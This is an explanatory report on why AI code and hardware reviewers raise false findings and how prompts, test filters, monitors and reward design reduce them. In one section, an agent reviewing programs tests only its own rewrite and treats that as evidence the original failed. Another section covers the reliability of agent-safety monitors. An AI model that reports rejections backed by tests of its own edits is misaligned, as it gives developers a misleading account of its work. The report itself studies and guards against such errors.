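When Phi-4-mini reasoned at length, the strict persona cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, because it began to reject correct answers. When it gave a one-word verdict, the same persona lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The larger Qwen3-14B lost 0.2 points or less with the strict persona in either format. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so these figures don't show exactly how many more correct answers Phi-4-mini rejected.

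The judges also had the correct answer to each question, so they had little to work out. The contrast with the results on vulnerable code suggests that wording matters less when the reviewer has a reliable way to check the work, though the two experiments used different models and changed different parts of the prompt.

#### An explicit "none", and the number of issues

Stating that "none" is a valid answer and asking for a particular number of issues are two of the simplest changes a developer could make, but there is the least evidence about their effects. Both Arslan's auditor and GPT-6 Astra, in Liu and Yang's audits, were allowed to report nothing. The auditor accused nobody when the agents had stayed silent, while GPT-6 Astra reported problems in most of the unflawed models. Neither study compared results with and without this permission, so its effect is unknown.

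Asking a reviewer for five issues presupposes that there are five. An easy way to test whether this produces false findings would be to give a reviewer the same flawless items and ask for one issue, five issues, or any that exist. Without such a test, it is safest not to ask for a number.

#### Reviewers that find too little

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics assessed answers proposed by another model. With every pair of models, the critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. In at least 85% of the mistaken endorsements, the critic had accepted the other model's framing of the problem without checking it.

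In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a model looked for defects in written software requirements and almost always missed incorrect ones. A reviewing model may therefore overlook flaws as readily as it invents them. Critics that read a persuasive argument for an answer may accept the argument, much as other reviewers accept an accusation.

### Twelve reviewers of hardware modules

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud) shows more clearly what happens when the request doesn't assume a bug. Its prompt asks whether a hardware module is consistent with its specification, and lets the reviewer abstain if the evidence is insufficient. One warning in the prompt does lean toward finding a bug: "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct."

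The benchmark has 114 matched pairs of correct and buggy modules. In 97 of them, the bug is a real mistake a language model made when writing the circuit, and in the other 17, an engineer introduced the bug by hand. Simulation confirmed that each correct module passes its tests and each buggy one fails them.

A label audit removed six other pairs whose "buggy" modules implemented the right logic and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. Those pairs had accounted for half of the apparent misses (59 of 118), so wrong labels can inflate the miss rate as well as the false-alarm rate.

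The table shows results for the remaining pairs, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended thinking as two reviewers. Length is the median number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the reviewer generated when its verdict was right, including any hidden reasoning.

| Reviewer | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 1.8% | 2.6% | 555 |
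| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 384 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% | 620 |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 874 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 79 |

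Eleven of the twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Together, the twelve wrongly rejected 325 correct modules and missed 59 bugs.

Every reviewer correctly rejected the module that conflicts with its own specification, but each false-alarm count includes that rejection. Removing it hardly changes the counts for the weakest reviewers, but it lowers Claude Haiku 5.5's count from two false alarms to one in 113 modules.

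#### Why they rejected correct modules

Mahmud found three recurring causes. Reviewers misapplied the rules of Verilog, as when Gemini 3.8 Flash thought the shift operation would lose bits. They added requirements about timing, resets or coding conventions that the specification didn't contain. They also rejected legal constructions from SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language, apparently because they expected an older style.

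The 86 rejections of correct modules by five of the reviewers fall into four groups. In 38, the reviewer was wrong about things such as the width of a value, the encoding of a circuit's states or the limits of an input. Another 30 concerned timing and resets, and 15 concerned language style or undefined values. In the remaining three, the reviewer's explanation contradicted its verdict. GPT-4.1 mini produced 61 of the 86 rejections, so these proportions mostly describe one weak reviewer.

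Mistakes about widths and timing look like failures to understand the circuit, which supports the inability explanation. Objections to newer but legal constructions could be habits learned from human reviewers, as the training-data explanation would suggest, but a model that didn't know the newer rules would make the same objections.

#### Whether the reasons for correct rejections were right

The graders judged that 1,234 of the 1,309 correct rejections of buggy modules (94%) named the actual bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in all 113 of its correct rejections. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 84 of the 114 buggy modules but explained the bug correctly in only 47 of them, so counting only its verdicts makes it look almost twice as good at finding bugs as it was.

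The two graders agreed on 93% of the explanations, and a third model decided the rest. Both graders rated reviewers from their own companies more favorably, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so by as much as 9 points. Anyone who uses models to check a reviewer's findings should therefore include a grader from a different company.

### Putting the reason before the verdict

When the answer format puts the verdict before the explanation, as in Jin and Chen's prompts, a model without hidden reasoning can use the explanation only to defend or contradict the verdict.

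Mahmud first told the reviewer to give its reason before its verdict instead of after, and to trace the circuit's signals, operators and timing step by step. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. Mahmud then tested each change separately on the same three models. The table gives the average over the three.

| Format | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
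|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, short reason | 73.5% | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Verdict first, then trace the logic | 72.2% | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Short reason first, then verdict | 81.4% | 28.1% | 8.8% |
| Trace the logic first, then verdict | 86.7% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Moving the short reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 7.9 points. Asking the model to trace the logic after the verdict lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, although it roughly tripled the length of the answers. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 13.2 points, twice the 6.6 points (7.9 − 1.3) expected if they worked independently. Tracing the logic therefore helps when the model does it before choosing a verdict.

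Once the reason came first, tracing added 8.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5.3 for Gemma, but 2.2 for GPT-4.1 mini, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

The new format made these reviewers better at telling buggy modules from correct ones, as well as more lenient. Their average *J* rose from 0.47 to 0.73, a far larger change than the wording produced in the vulnerability experiment. But GPT-4.1's miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.6% to 14.0%, while Gemma's stayed at 3.5%. If 10 of every 100 modules had bugs, GPT-4.1 would wrongly reject about 17 correct modules instead of 53, and would miss about one bug instead of almost none.

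These averages probably overstate the usual gain, because Mahmud chose the three models that had improved most. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points for the other nine. Among them, GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate fell from 28.9% to 19.3%. Llama's fell from 41.2% to 28.9%, but its miss rate rose by nearly 10 points, so it gained almost nothing overall. Models that already reasoned at length changed little, as the early-commitment explanation predicts.

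The benefit of reasoning before giving a verdict also depends on how much there is to work out. Laddha and colleagues found that 8 of 13 judges were more accurate on mathematics when they gave one-word verdicts than when they reasoned step by step. The prompt included the correct answer, so the judges only had to compare two results. On general reasoning questions, where the comparison was less mechanical, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. One small model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

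#### Answers that contradicted their own verdict

In 15 answers that began with a verdict, the model then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. One module was meant to compute XNOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs match. The module inverted both inputs and applied XOR, which returns 1 when they differ. Inverting both inputs doesn't change whether they differ, so the result was still XOR. Gemma gave the verdict "correct" with full confidence, then explained that the module computed XOR instead of XNOR and called it buggy.

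The reverse also happened when GPT-4.1 mini rejected a correct module and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct." When the reviewers gave their reason before their verdict, the verdict was right in all 15 cases.

The explanation contradicted the verdict in 15 of 2,736 answers, or about one in 180. That is far too few to account for the 325 rejections of correct modules, and in nearly all of those the explanation supported the wrong verdict. Putting the reason first corrected many more than 15 verdicts, so it seems that models often produce explanations that fit the verdict they have already written. A developer who looks only for contradictions will miss most of the errors the format causes.

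#### Asking again and taking a vote

Mahmud had Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4 review each module five times, with some randomness in the output, and took each model's majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. Voting would remove many false alarms if they were random, but the models usually repeated their answers. All five votes agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, and GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of the 228 modules. More votes are unlikely to correct mistakes that a model makes every time.

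Farrag saw verdicts change more often. When the review was repeated on correct programs that had been rejected, the verdict changed in about one in six cases. That sample contained only rejected programs, which are more likely to be borderline cases than programs from a full set.

The best majority vote of three models from different companies reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the best single reviewer under the standard prompt, but Mahmud picked that combination after seeing the results. When Mahmud chose the three models on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, the vote matched the best single reviewer.

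Agreement between reviewers may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those. An engineer could accept the verdicts on which they agree and simulate the other nine modules.

Mahmud also showed reviewers both modules in a pair and asked which one met the specification. Most did this more reliably than they judged each module on its own, but a real review has no correct copy to compare with. Some weaker models favoured whichever module came first. Llama changed its answer on 20 of the 114 pairs when the order was reversed.

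### How much the role can explain

Mahmud's twelve reviewers all had the same role, prompt and modules, yet GPT-4.1 rejected more than thirty times as many correct modules as Claude Haiku 5.5. The role therefore can't be enough on its own to cause false findings, but it may still contribute, since some models could be more sensitive to it than others.

The amount of text the reviewers generated matches the results more closely. The five that typically generated fewer than 100 tokens rejected 29% to 59% of the correct modules. The other seven, which generated more, rejected 2% to 16%. This fits both early commitment and inability, because a reviewer that writes very little may have worked out very little. The pattern is only rough, since the seven are also mostly stronger models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did equally well with and without extended thinking.

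The choice of reviewer also mattered more than the choice of prompt in Farrag's experiment. Jin and Chen argue that the explain-and-fix prompt has its effect because a model that has to supply a fix starts to assume there is a defect. They may be right, but the assumption did much less harm in the newer reviewers.

These results suggest that the opportunity for false findings comes mostly from reviewers' inability to judge the work, and that wording and format influence what they do when unsure. The experiments on wording fit well with Jin and Chen's description of prompt design as "a bias control mechanism rather than a guaranteed accuracy booster". Putting the reasoning first is the exception, because it made some reviewers more accurate. A developer should therefore compare several models on clean items before spending much time on the prompt.

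### A prompt and an answer format

This sample prompt is for a reviewer that compares a program with a written requirement:

```text
Below are a requirement and a program. Does the program meet
the requirement? Judge it only by what the requirement states.

First, trace what the program does and compare it with the
requirement, step by step.

Then list every place where the program breaks the requirement. For each one, quote the part of the requirement that it breaks and give an input that leads to a wrong result. If there are none, return an empty list. An empty list is a valid answer.

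Give your verdict last. If you cannot decide from the
information here, answer "cannot tell" and name what is missing.
```

The answer has its fields in the same order:

```json
{
  "trace": "what the program does, compared with the requirement",
  "findings": [
    {
      "requirement": "the words that the program breaks",
      "input": "an input that shows the fault",
      "expected": "the result that the requirement demands",
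      "actual": "the result that the program gives"
    }
  ],
  "verdict": "meets, fails or cannot tell",
  "missing": "the information needed to decide, if any"
}
```

The order of the fields matters, so a developer should check that the model and any software around it preserve that order. In Mahmud's experiment on format, every valid answer did. The evidence for the individual features is uneven:

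| Feature | Tested? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open question instead of a request for violations | Yes | It reduced false alarms and catches by similar amounts in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues. |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Yes | It greatly reduced false alarms for three of Mahmud's reviewers, but two of them missed more bugs. |
| Step-by-step trace | Yes | It helped Mahmud's reviewers only when it came before the verdict. |
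| No request for a fix | Yes | Jin and Chen and Farrag both found more false alarms when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. |
| Permission to return an empty list | Not separately | Several prompts include it, with very different results. |
| Permission to abstain | Not separately | Mahmud's reviewers had it, but none of them abstained under the standard prompt. |
| Quoted requirement and failing input | Not in this form | Yang and colleagues found that asking for quoted evidence raised false alarms for three of four monitors. |
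| No set number of findings | No | It avoids presupposing that a certain number exist. |

The complete prompt is also untested. The request for a quotation and a failing input is the riskiest part, because a reviewer may invent them to fill the fields. The prompt includes this request because a developer can run the input and see whether the program fails.

Allowing a reviewer to abstain may achieve little on its own. In Mahmud's main test, the twelve reviewers gave 2,736 answers and never abstained, though hundreds of the answers were wrong. Their stated confidence was not a reliable substitute. Gemma reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and was wrong about 48 of the 228. A team that wants a reviewer to send uncertain cases to a person should first count how often the reviewer abstains on cases it would otherwise get wrong.

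## Checking each finding before it is reported

With the sample prompt, the reviewer has to give an input that produces a wrong result, along with the correct result according to the requirement. Software can run the program on that input before a developer reads the finding. If the program produces the correct result, the finding is false and the software can drop it. A finding that includes nothing to test should be either withheld or marked as unconfirmed.

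Suppose a reviewer reports three flaws in the function that counts how many exam scores reach the pass mark. The first finding is that `count_passes([50], 50)` leaves out the score of 50 and should return 1. Running the call shows that it does return 1, so the finding is wrong. The second is that `count_passes([120], 50)` should raise an error. This call does return 1 without an error, but the requirement sets no maximum score, so it does not support the finding. The third, that the algorithm "does not count the scores properly", is too vague to check by running the code.

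A few lines of code are enough for the first test:

```python
def check_finding(program, finding):
    outcome = run(program, finding["input"])
    if outcome == "could not run":
        return "unconfirmed"
    if outcome == finding["expected"]:
        return "drop"
    return "compare with the requirement"
```

Here `run` must execute the program exactly as submitted. A crash counts as an outcome, since it may be the flaw. "Could not run" means the test never started, for instance because a library was missing.

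Not every kind of work can be run, so a reviewer's findings may need a weaker check. These are the main options, from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

| Check | What it can settle | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | Whether the program gives the result the finding describes | The input may be invalid, or the expected result wrong |
| Compare with the requirement | Whether the expected result is one the author had to deliver | The requirement may be silent or ambiguous |
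| Apply a statistical test | Whether a mismatch with data is larger than chance would produce | A real mismatch may be too small to matter |
| Ask a second model | Whether the finding looks plausible to another reader | Both models may make the same mistake |

### The fix-guided filter

Jin and Chen designed a filter that works even when the reviewer names no failing input, as long as it proposes a fix. If the program has a real flaw and the fix repairs it, the original and fixed versions must behave differently on some valid input. If nobody can find such an input, the flaw may not exist.

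The filter acts only on rejections. GPT-4o first writes extra test inputs that fit the requirement and its examples. Software then runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on the extra inputs, and decides as follows:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Reverse the rejection |
| Passes | Fails | Reverse the rejection |
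| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the reviewer again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

If a reviewer rejects `count_passes` and offers a version that sorts the scores before counting them, both versions always give the same count, so the filter accepts the original. The filter also accepts the original if the reviewer's version replaces `>=` with `>`, because that version fails any test with a score equal to the pass mark. But if the reviewer rejects the faulty `largest`, which starts from 0, and offers a proper fix, the fix returns −1 for the list [−3, −1] while the original returns 0, so the filter keeps the rejection.

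The filter more than halved the five original reviewers' average false-alarm rate on every benchmark. The miss rates here are averages of the five models' published rates.

| Benchmark | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

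Misses rose most on QuixBugs, where the tests are weakest. Gemini's published miss rate fell slightly on two benchmarks. The filter can't have caused this, because it only turns rejections into acceptances. The "before" and "after" figures probably come from separate runs, so differences of about a point may be noise.

Filtering was easier in this experiment than it would be in practice. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a developer reviewing new code wouldn't have. The reviewers also rejected a large number of correct programs, so there were many errors for the filter to reverse.

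### The filter in the replication

Farrag reran the filter's code on the six newer reviewers, with GPT-6 Luna writing the extra inputs. The reviewers had rejected Python programs labelled correct 195 times, each time with a fix that the filter could use. The filter reversed 62 of these rejections, or 32%:

| What the runs showed | Rejections | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The fix and the program always gave the same outputs | 39 | Reversed |
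| Only the fix failed | 23 | Reversed |
| The two gave different outputs on some input | 82 | Kept |
| Only the program crashed or failed to finish | 35 | Kept |
| Inconclusive | 16 | Kept |

With the filter, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, a much smaller drop than in the original study. But many of the remaining rejections counted as false alarms were justified.

Farrag replayed the 82 cases in which the outputs differed. In 64 of them, the requirement allowed the input that produced the different outputs. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of those 64 and the original program's output in 2. Most of the inputs that crashed the original program were also valid. They included negative or fractional numbers, text with non-English characters and integers too large for floating-point arithmetic, none of which the benchmark's tests had included. The filter had come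 across the wrong labels that the label audit missed.

Farrag's later search for defects makes it possible to sort the 195 rejections by whether the program turned out to be faulty:

| Program | Rejection reversed | Rejection kept |
|---|---|---|
| Defect later confirmed | 32 | 105 |
| No defect confirmed | 30 | 28 |

The filter therefore reversed 52% of the rejections that still look false and 23% of the rejections of faulty programs. That difference is useful, but the filter is far from separating the two groups cleanly. These shares are approximate because some of the confirmed defects appear only with extreme inputs, and the programs without a confirmed defect include ambiguous cases.

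The filter worked about as well without the benchmark's hidden tests. Using only the examples printed in the requirement, it lowered the false-alarm rate to 8.5%. Most of the reversals came from comparing the two versions on generated inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. But the inputs must be valid. For QuixBugs tasks on graphs, GPT-6 Luna produced malformed data, and at least five reversals were based on inputs that tested nothing relevant.

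The rule about failing fixes could dismiss a correct finding, since a reviewer can spot a real bug and still write a bad fix. This seems to be uncommon. When the reviewers rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the available tests, and 85.1% did on the two strongest test suites. Without the rule, the filter would have lowered false alarms only to 10.0%.

Testing a fix can also keep a developer from breaking a working program in response to a false finding. Of 406 fixes for programs labelled correct, 71 failed the tests or did not run. After Farrag excluded the programs with confirmed defects, 35 of the remaining 121 fixes (29%) failed or did not run.

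### Giving the reviewer test results

A simpler approach is to run some tests first and include the results in the prompt. Farrag ran each program on the examples printed in its requirement and showed the reviewer the returned value, the expected value and whether they matched. This lowered the false-alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7) and the miss rate by 0.5 points. After the disputed labels were settled, the drop in the false-alarm rate was 0.4 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

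The results sometimes push reviewers towards rejection. Among programs labelled correct, 96 rejections became acceptances, but 57 acceptances became rejections. The stronger Claude Opus 5.5's rejection rate on these programs was 2.4 percentage points higher with the results than without them, though part of that increase may come from a change in how Farrag accessed the model.

The effect is probably small partly because the examples seldom address the reviewer's objection. If the objection is about negative numbers, three examples with positive numbers do little to answer it. Stronger evidence can help more. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which six reviewers saw the official test results for a coding agent's patches. Five of them then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. Those results nearly reveal whether a patch is acceptable,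 so the experiment shows the most that such evidence could do. In another study that Farrag cites, telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

Test results can be wrong. In Farrag's first version, reviewers received faulty evidence for 389 of 1,036 programs, including examples that were not in the requirement and wrong reports of whether a result matched. Farrag corrected the evidence and repeated the affected reviews. In a deployed tool, an error like this could lead a reviewer to report a bug in a sound program, with a test result that appears to support the report.

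### An agent that tested its own rewrite

A reviewer that is allowed to run code may not test its findings. In Farrag's trial of OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, the agent reviewed 300 HumanEval programs and ran commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. In two others, every attempt to run a program failed, and in the remaining one it ran the program as submitted.

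All 171 reviews ended in rejection. A successful run showed that the agent's version worked, but it was not evidence that the original was broken. If the original was correct, the agent had replaced one working program with another and counted the test as support for the rejection.

The prompt probably encouraged this, because it required a verdict, an explanation and then a fix, but no test of the original program. A developer can prevent the problem by having the agent name an input and an expected result, then having separate software run an untouched copy of the program on that input. If the agent runs its own tests, the log should show that the submitted program failed before any edit. Without such a failure, the finding stays unconfirmed.

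### Significance tests for criticisms of a statistical model

Some findings concern a mismatch between a scientific model and data. These can't be checked with a single failing input, because any model will differ from its data somewhat by chance. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to propose mismatches and a statistical test to decide which ones to report.

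GPT-4 Turbo reads a description of the data and the code of the statistical model. It then writes short Python functions, each of which computes one number that might expose a weakness. For a model of radon levels in houses, a function might compute how much more the readings vary in basements than on first floors. The statistical model generates many artificial datasets, and software applies the function to each of them and to the real data. If *T* is the function and there are *m* artificial datasets, the p-value is

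*p* = (number of artificial datasets with *T* at least as large as in the real data) / *m*

A small *p* means the statistical model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect, so the mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance.

Testing many proposals makes a false finding more likely. With 24 independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, a model with no flaws would fail at least one test with probability 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each proposal then needs a p-value of about 0.002 or less, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. There must be enough artificial datasets to measure probabilities this small.

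In one demonstration, Li, Vajipey and colleagues created radon data that depended on the floor and uranium levels, and added two irrelevant columns for county and soil. The model under review left out the floor. CriticAL proposed 20 criticisms, tested them and kept five, all of them correct. Four were that radon varied by floor, and the fifth was that the model got the range of values wrong, though it did not identify the cause. A language model that criticised the same model without the tests gave generic advice, and revisions based on it often added every available column.

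In tests on artificial cases where the model being checked was known to be right or wrong, the system's false-alarm rate closely followed the chosen threshold. The user can therefore set the rate in advance, and a weaker language model doesn't raise it, which is a rare advantage among the methods here. A weaker language model would propose less revealing statistics and miss more real flaws.

The test applies only to models that can generate artificial data, and it confirms only that a mismatch exists. With enough data, even a tiny mismatch becomes statistically significant. Many of the problems that GPT-6 Astra reported in the stroke models were real but too small to matter, and a significance test alone would not have excluded them. A reviewer of this kind also needs a minimum effect size for reporting a problem.

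### Ranking alarms that nobody can rerun

An alarm about an agent's conduct is harder to test, because running the agent's commands again doesn't show whether the user had allowed them. People usually have to judge these alarms, and they have time for only some of them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to choose which alarms to examine first.

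One study collected 510 alarms from three monitors in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Of these, 239 were false alarms about safe transcripts. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations, and it depends on how many unsafe transcripts the datasets contain.

The monitors' own risk scores did not separate the false alarms from the genuine ones. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a ranking model on 40 transcripts known to be safe and a larger set of unlabelled alarms. This approach, called positive-unlabelled learning, does not require anyone to label alarms beforehand.

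The monitor had passed all 40 safe transcripts, so none of them was a false alarm, meaning a safe transcript that the monitor flagged. A simple ranking model would therefore learn to tell passed transcripts from flagged ones and repeat the monitor's mistakes. To counter this, the method shifts the safe examples towards the boundary between passed and flagged transcripts and avoids treating every alarm as an example of unsafe behaviour. It then combines the rankings from several models trained this way and adjusts the result for similarities between transcripts.

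The table shows how many false alarms a person would find by reading the top of each list. The last row gives the average for a random order.

| Order of the alarms | First 27 | First 52 | First 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ranking method | 22.7 | 37.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a second judge | 18.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| Monitor's own score | 12.0 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Random order | 12.7 | 24.4 | 48.7 |

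The monitors' scores separated genuine alarms from false ones no better than chance, so raising a monitor's threshold would have discarded both at about the same rate. The comparison with a second judge is weaker evidence, because Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and a current model might do much better.

The method doesn't cancel any alarms, and the results support that choice. About four of the 27 alarms it ranked as most likely to be false were genuine. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 94 of the roughly 200 at the top of the list were false. The best earlier method tested found 66, but an operator who dismissed all of the roughly 200 alarms unread would have discarded more than 100 genuine ones.

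### Second-pass filters in code-review products

A second model is the easiest check to add, since it needs no tests and works on any kind of finding. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms from the Chinese technology company Tencent's static analyser, a program that searches code for bugs without running it. Of these alarms, 328 were false, and developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each alarm by hand. Methods that combined a language model with further static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms with high recall, and no method cost more than about $0.12 per alarm.

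If such a filter kept all 105 real bugs, the false share would fall from 76% to between 6% and 16%. But these alarms came from a conventional tool. Such alarms are often false because the tool reports a path through the code that the program can never take, so the model can check whether that path is possible. A vague objection from another language model gives it less to check.

Cloudflare, which has built a system that uses language models to find bugs, recommends a separate validator that cannot file findings of its own. Otherwise the validator could add claims that nothing has checked. Developers can use such a validator, also called a meta-verifier, in training as well as in a finished product.

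#### Anthropic and OpenAI

In Anthropic's code review tool, several agents look for bugs in a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). A further step then checks each candidate against the code's actual behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The share that was actually false is probably higher, because engineers may ignore a false finding without marking it. Anthropic published no miss rate and no results without the verification step, so the effect of that step is unknown.

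OpenAI relies more on training and access to tools than on a separate filter. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Training it specifically for review improved the results further, according to people who assessed its comments on open-source projects. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments.

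#### Cursor

Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot* gives the most detailed account of such a filter. When Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Bugbot reviewer in 2025, Bugbot read each code change eight times, with the parts in a different order each time. It discarded any bug found in only one pass and sent the rest to a validator model. Kaplan considers the repeated passes one of the most effective early improvements. Mahmud, however, found that voting helped little when the same model reviewed the same module five times. Changing the order may make the model less likely to repeat the same mistake across passes.

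Cursor measures the resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that the code's author fixes before the change is merged. A language model decides whether each bug was fixed, and Cursor's staff checked its decisions with the code's authors while developing the measure. The rate rose from 52% at launch to over 70% by January 2026, while the number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7.

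The eight passes and the validator were already in place when the rate was 52%, so they can't explain the later improvement. Kaplan attributes the largest gains to a new design in which an agent decides what to investigate. That agent was too cautious at first, so Cursor rewrote the prompts to make it report more.

Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, treats every unresolved finding as a false positive. That is too simple, because a developer may leave a real but minor bug unfixed, or change sound code just to satisfy the reviewer. In Zhao's comparison of six products, Bugbot had the highest share of findings resolved, at 78%, while OpenAI's Codex had 45%. However, Cursor, which makes Bugbot, ran the comparison, and the products reviewed different code changes.

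#### Sashiko

Sashiko reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel. It looks for different kinds of problem in seven stages, then merges duplicates, weighs each concern against the reasons for dismissing it, and verifies whatever remains. Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* reports that it found 53.6% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 changes that developers later had to fix. Based on limited manual checks, it puts the false positive rate "well within 20% range" and adds that most of the false positives are debatable.

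Kernel developers disagree about whether that is good enough. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) recounts that Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer, cited a hit rate of about 60%, and that another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, replied that this was the rate for whole reviews, not individual comments. For example, if ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of them have one correct comment while the other four have none, the hit rate for reviews is 60%, but 24 of the 30 comments are wrong.

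In *Stop false review statements* (May 2026), Kozlowski complained that Sashiko's reviews contained many false positives and misleading comments. A reply in the same discussion, *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026), reported that developers of the ext4 file system had found the false-positive rate low enough, after first running a trial in which only patch authors and the maintainer received the reviews. Both accounts may be accurate, since the quality of Sashiko's instructions varies between parts of the kernel.

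### Real flaws that filters discard

A filter that only removes findings can't catch anything the reviewer missed, so it can only lower the catch rate or leave it unchanged. In the replication, the fix-guided filter turned 11 correct rejections of buggy programs into acceptances, raising the miss rate from 0.8% to 1.2%. At those rates, a team reviewing 10,000 programs, 1,000 of them buggy, would avoid about 350 false rejections and miss about four more bugs.

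The filter wrongly accepted more programs than that count shows, because the count leaves out the 32 reversals on faulty programs labelled "correct". Weak tests also raise the number. When Farrag ran the filter with the released MBPP tests, whose assertions never executed, the number of buggy programs it accepted after the reviewers had rejected them rose from 11 to 19.

Checking findings with a second model can cause more real problems to be missed. In Anthropic's Claude Code monitor, for example, the second check removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the miss rate. For code-review products, the increase in missed problems is mostly unpublished. Trębacz and colleagues accept "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for fewer false alarms but give no figure. Gushchin, one of Sashiko's developers, writes in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026) that early prompts designed to avoid false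 positives missed real issues, but that he has no hard data. He asks for a vetted set of perfect commits to measure false positives against, though Stoakes doubted that the kernel contains any.

A team can estimate how many real flaws in its own code the filter discards by saving the dropped findings and having someone check a random sample. If the filter drops 500 findings in a month and 4 of a sample of 100 turn out to be real, it has discarded about 20 real flaws. Findings that the filter could not test belong in a separate count. Instead of deleting them, the team could send them only to the author and the maintainer, as the ext4 developers did with Sashiko's reviews in their trial.

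## Training models to report that nothing is wrong

Training can make a reviewer write fewer false findings, whereas a filter removes them after they are written. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many reviews, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. A reviewer learns to return an empty list only if an empty list sometimes gets a higher reward than a list of findings.

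### How the reward shapes the reviewer

Suppose again that a reviewer sees 80 clean programs and 20 flawed ones, and flags 12 of the clean ones and 18 of the flawed ones. The table compares this reviewer with one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. A reviewer earns one point for each flawed program it flags.

| Reward scheme | Flags all 100 | Flags 30 | Flags none |
|---|---|---|---|
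| No penalty for false alarms | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.5, but only the flawed programs | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.5, all programs | −20 | 12 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2, all programs | −140 | −6 | 0 |

If false alarms carry no penalty, a reviewer scores highest by flagging every program. Adding a penalty changes nothing if every training program is flawed, because no flag can then be a false alarm. If the training set includes programs without flaws and the penalty is moderate, a more careful reviewer scores higher than one that flags everything. If the penalty is heavy, even the careful reviewer would score better by reporting no flaws.

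To see where the change happens, let *p* be the probability that a program is flawed, given what the reviewer has seen of it. Let *b* be the reward for catching a flaw and *c* the penalty for a false alarm. Flagging earns *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average and silence earns 0, so flagging pays when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

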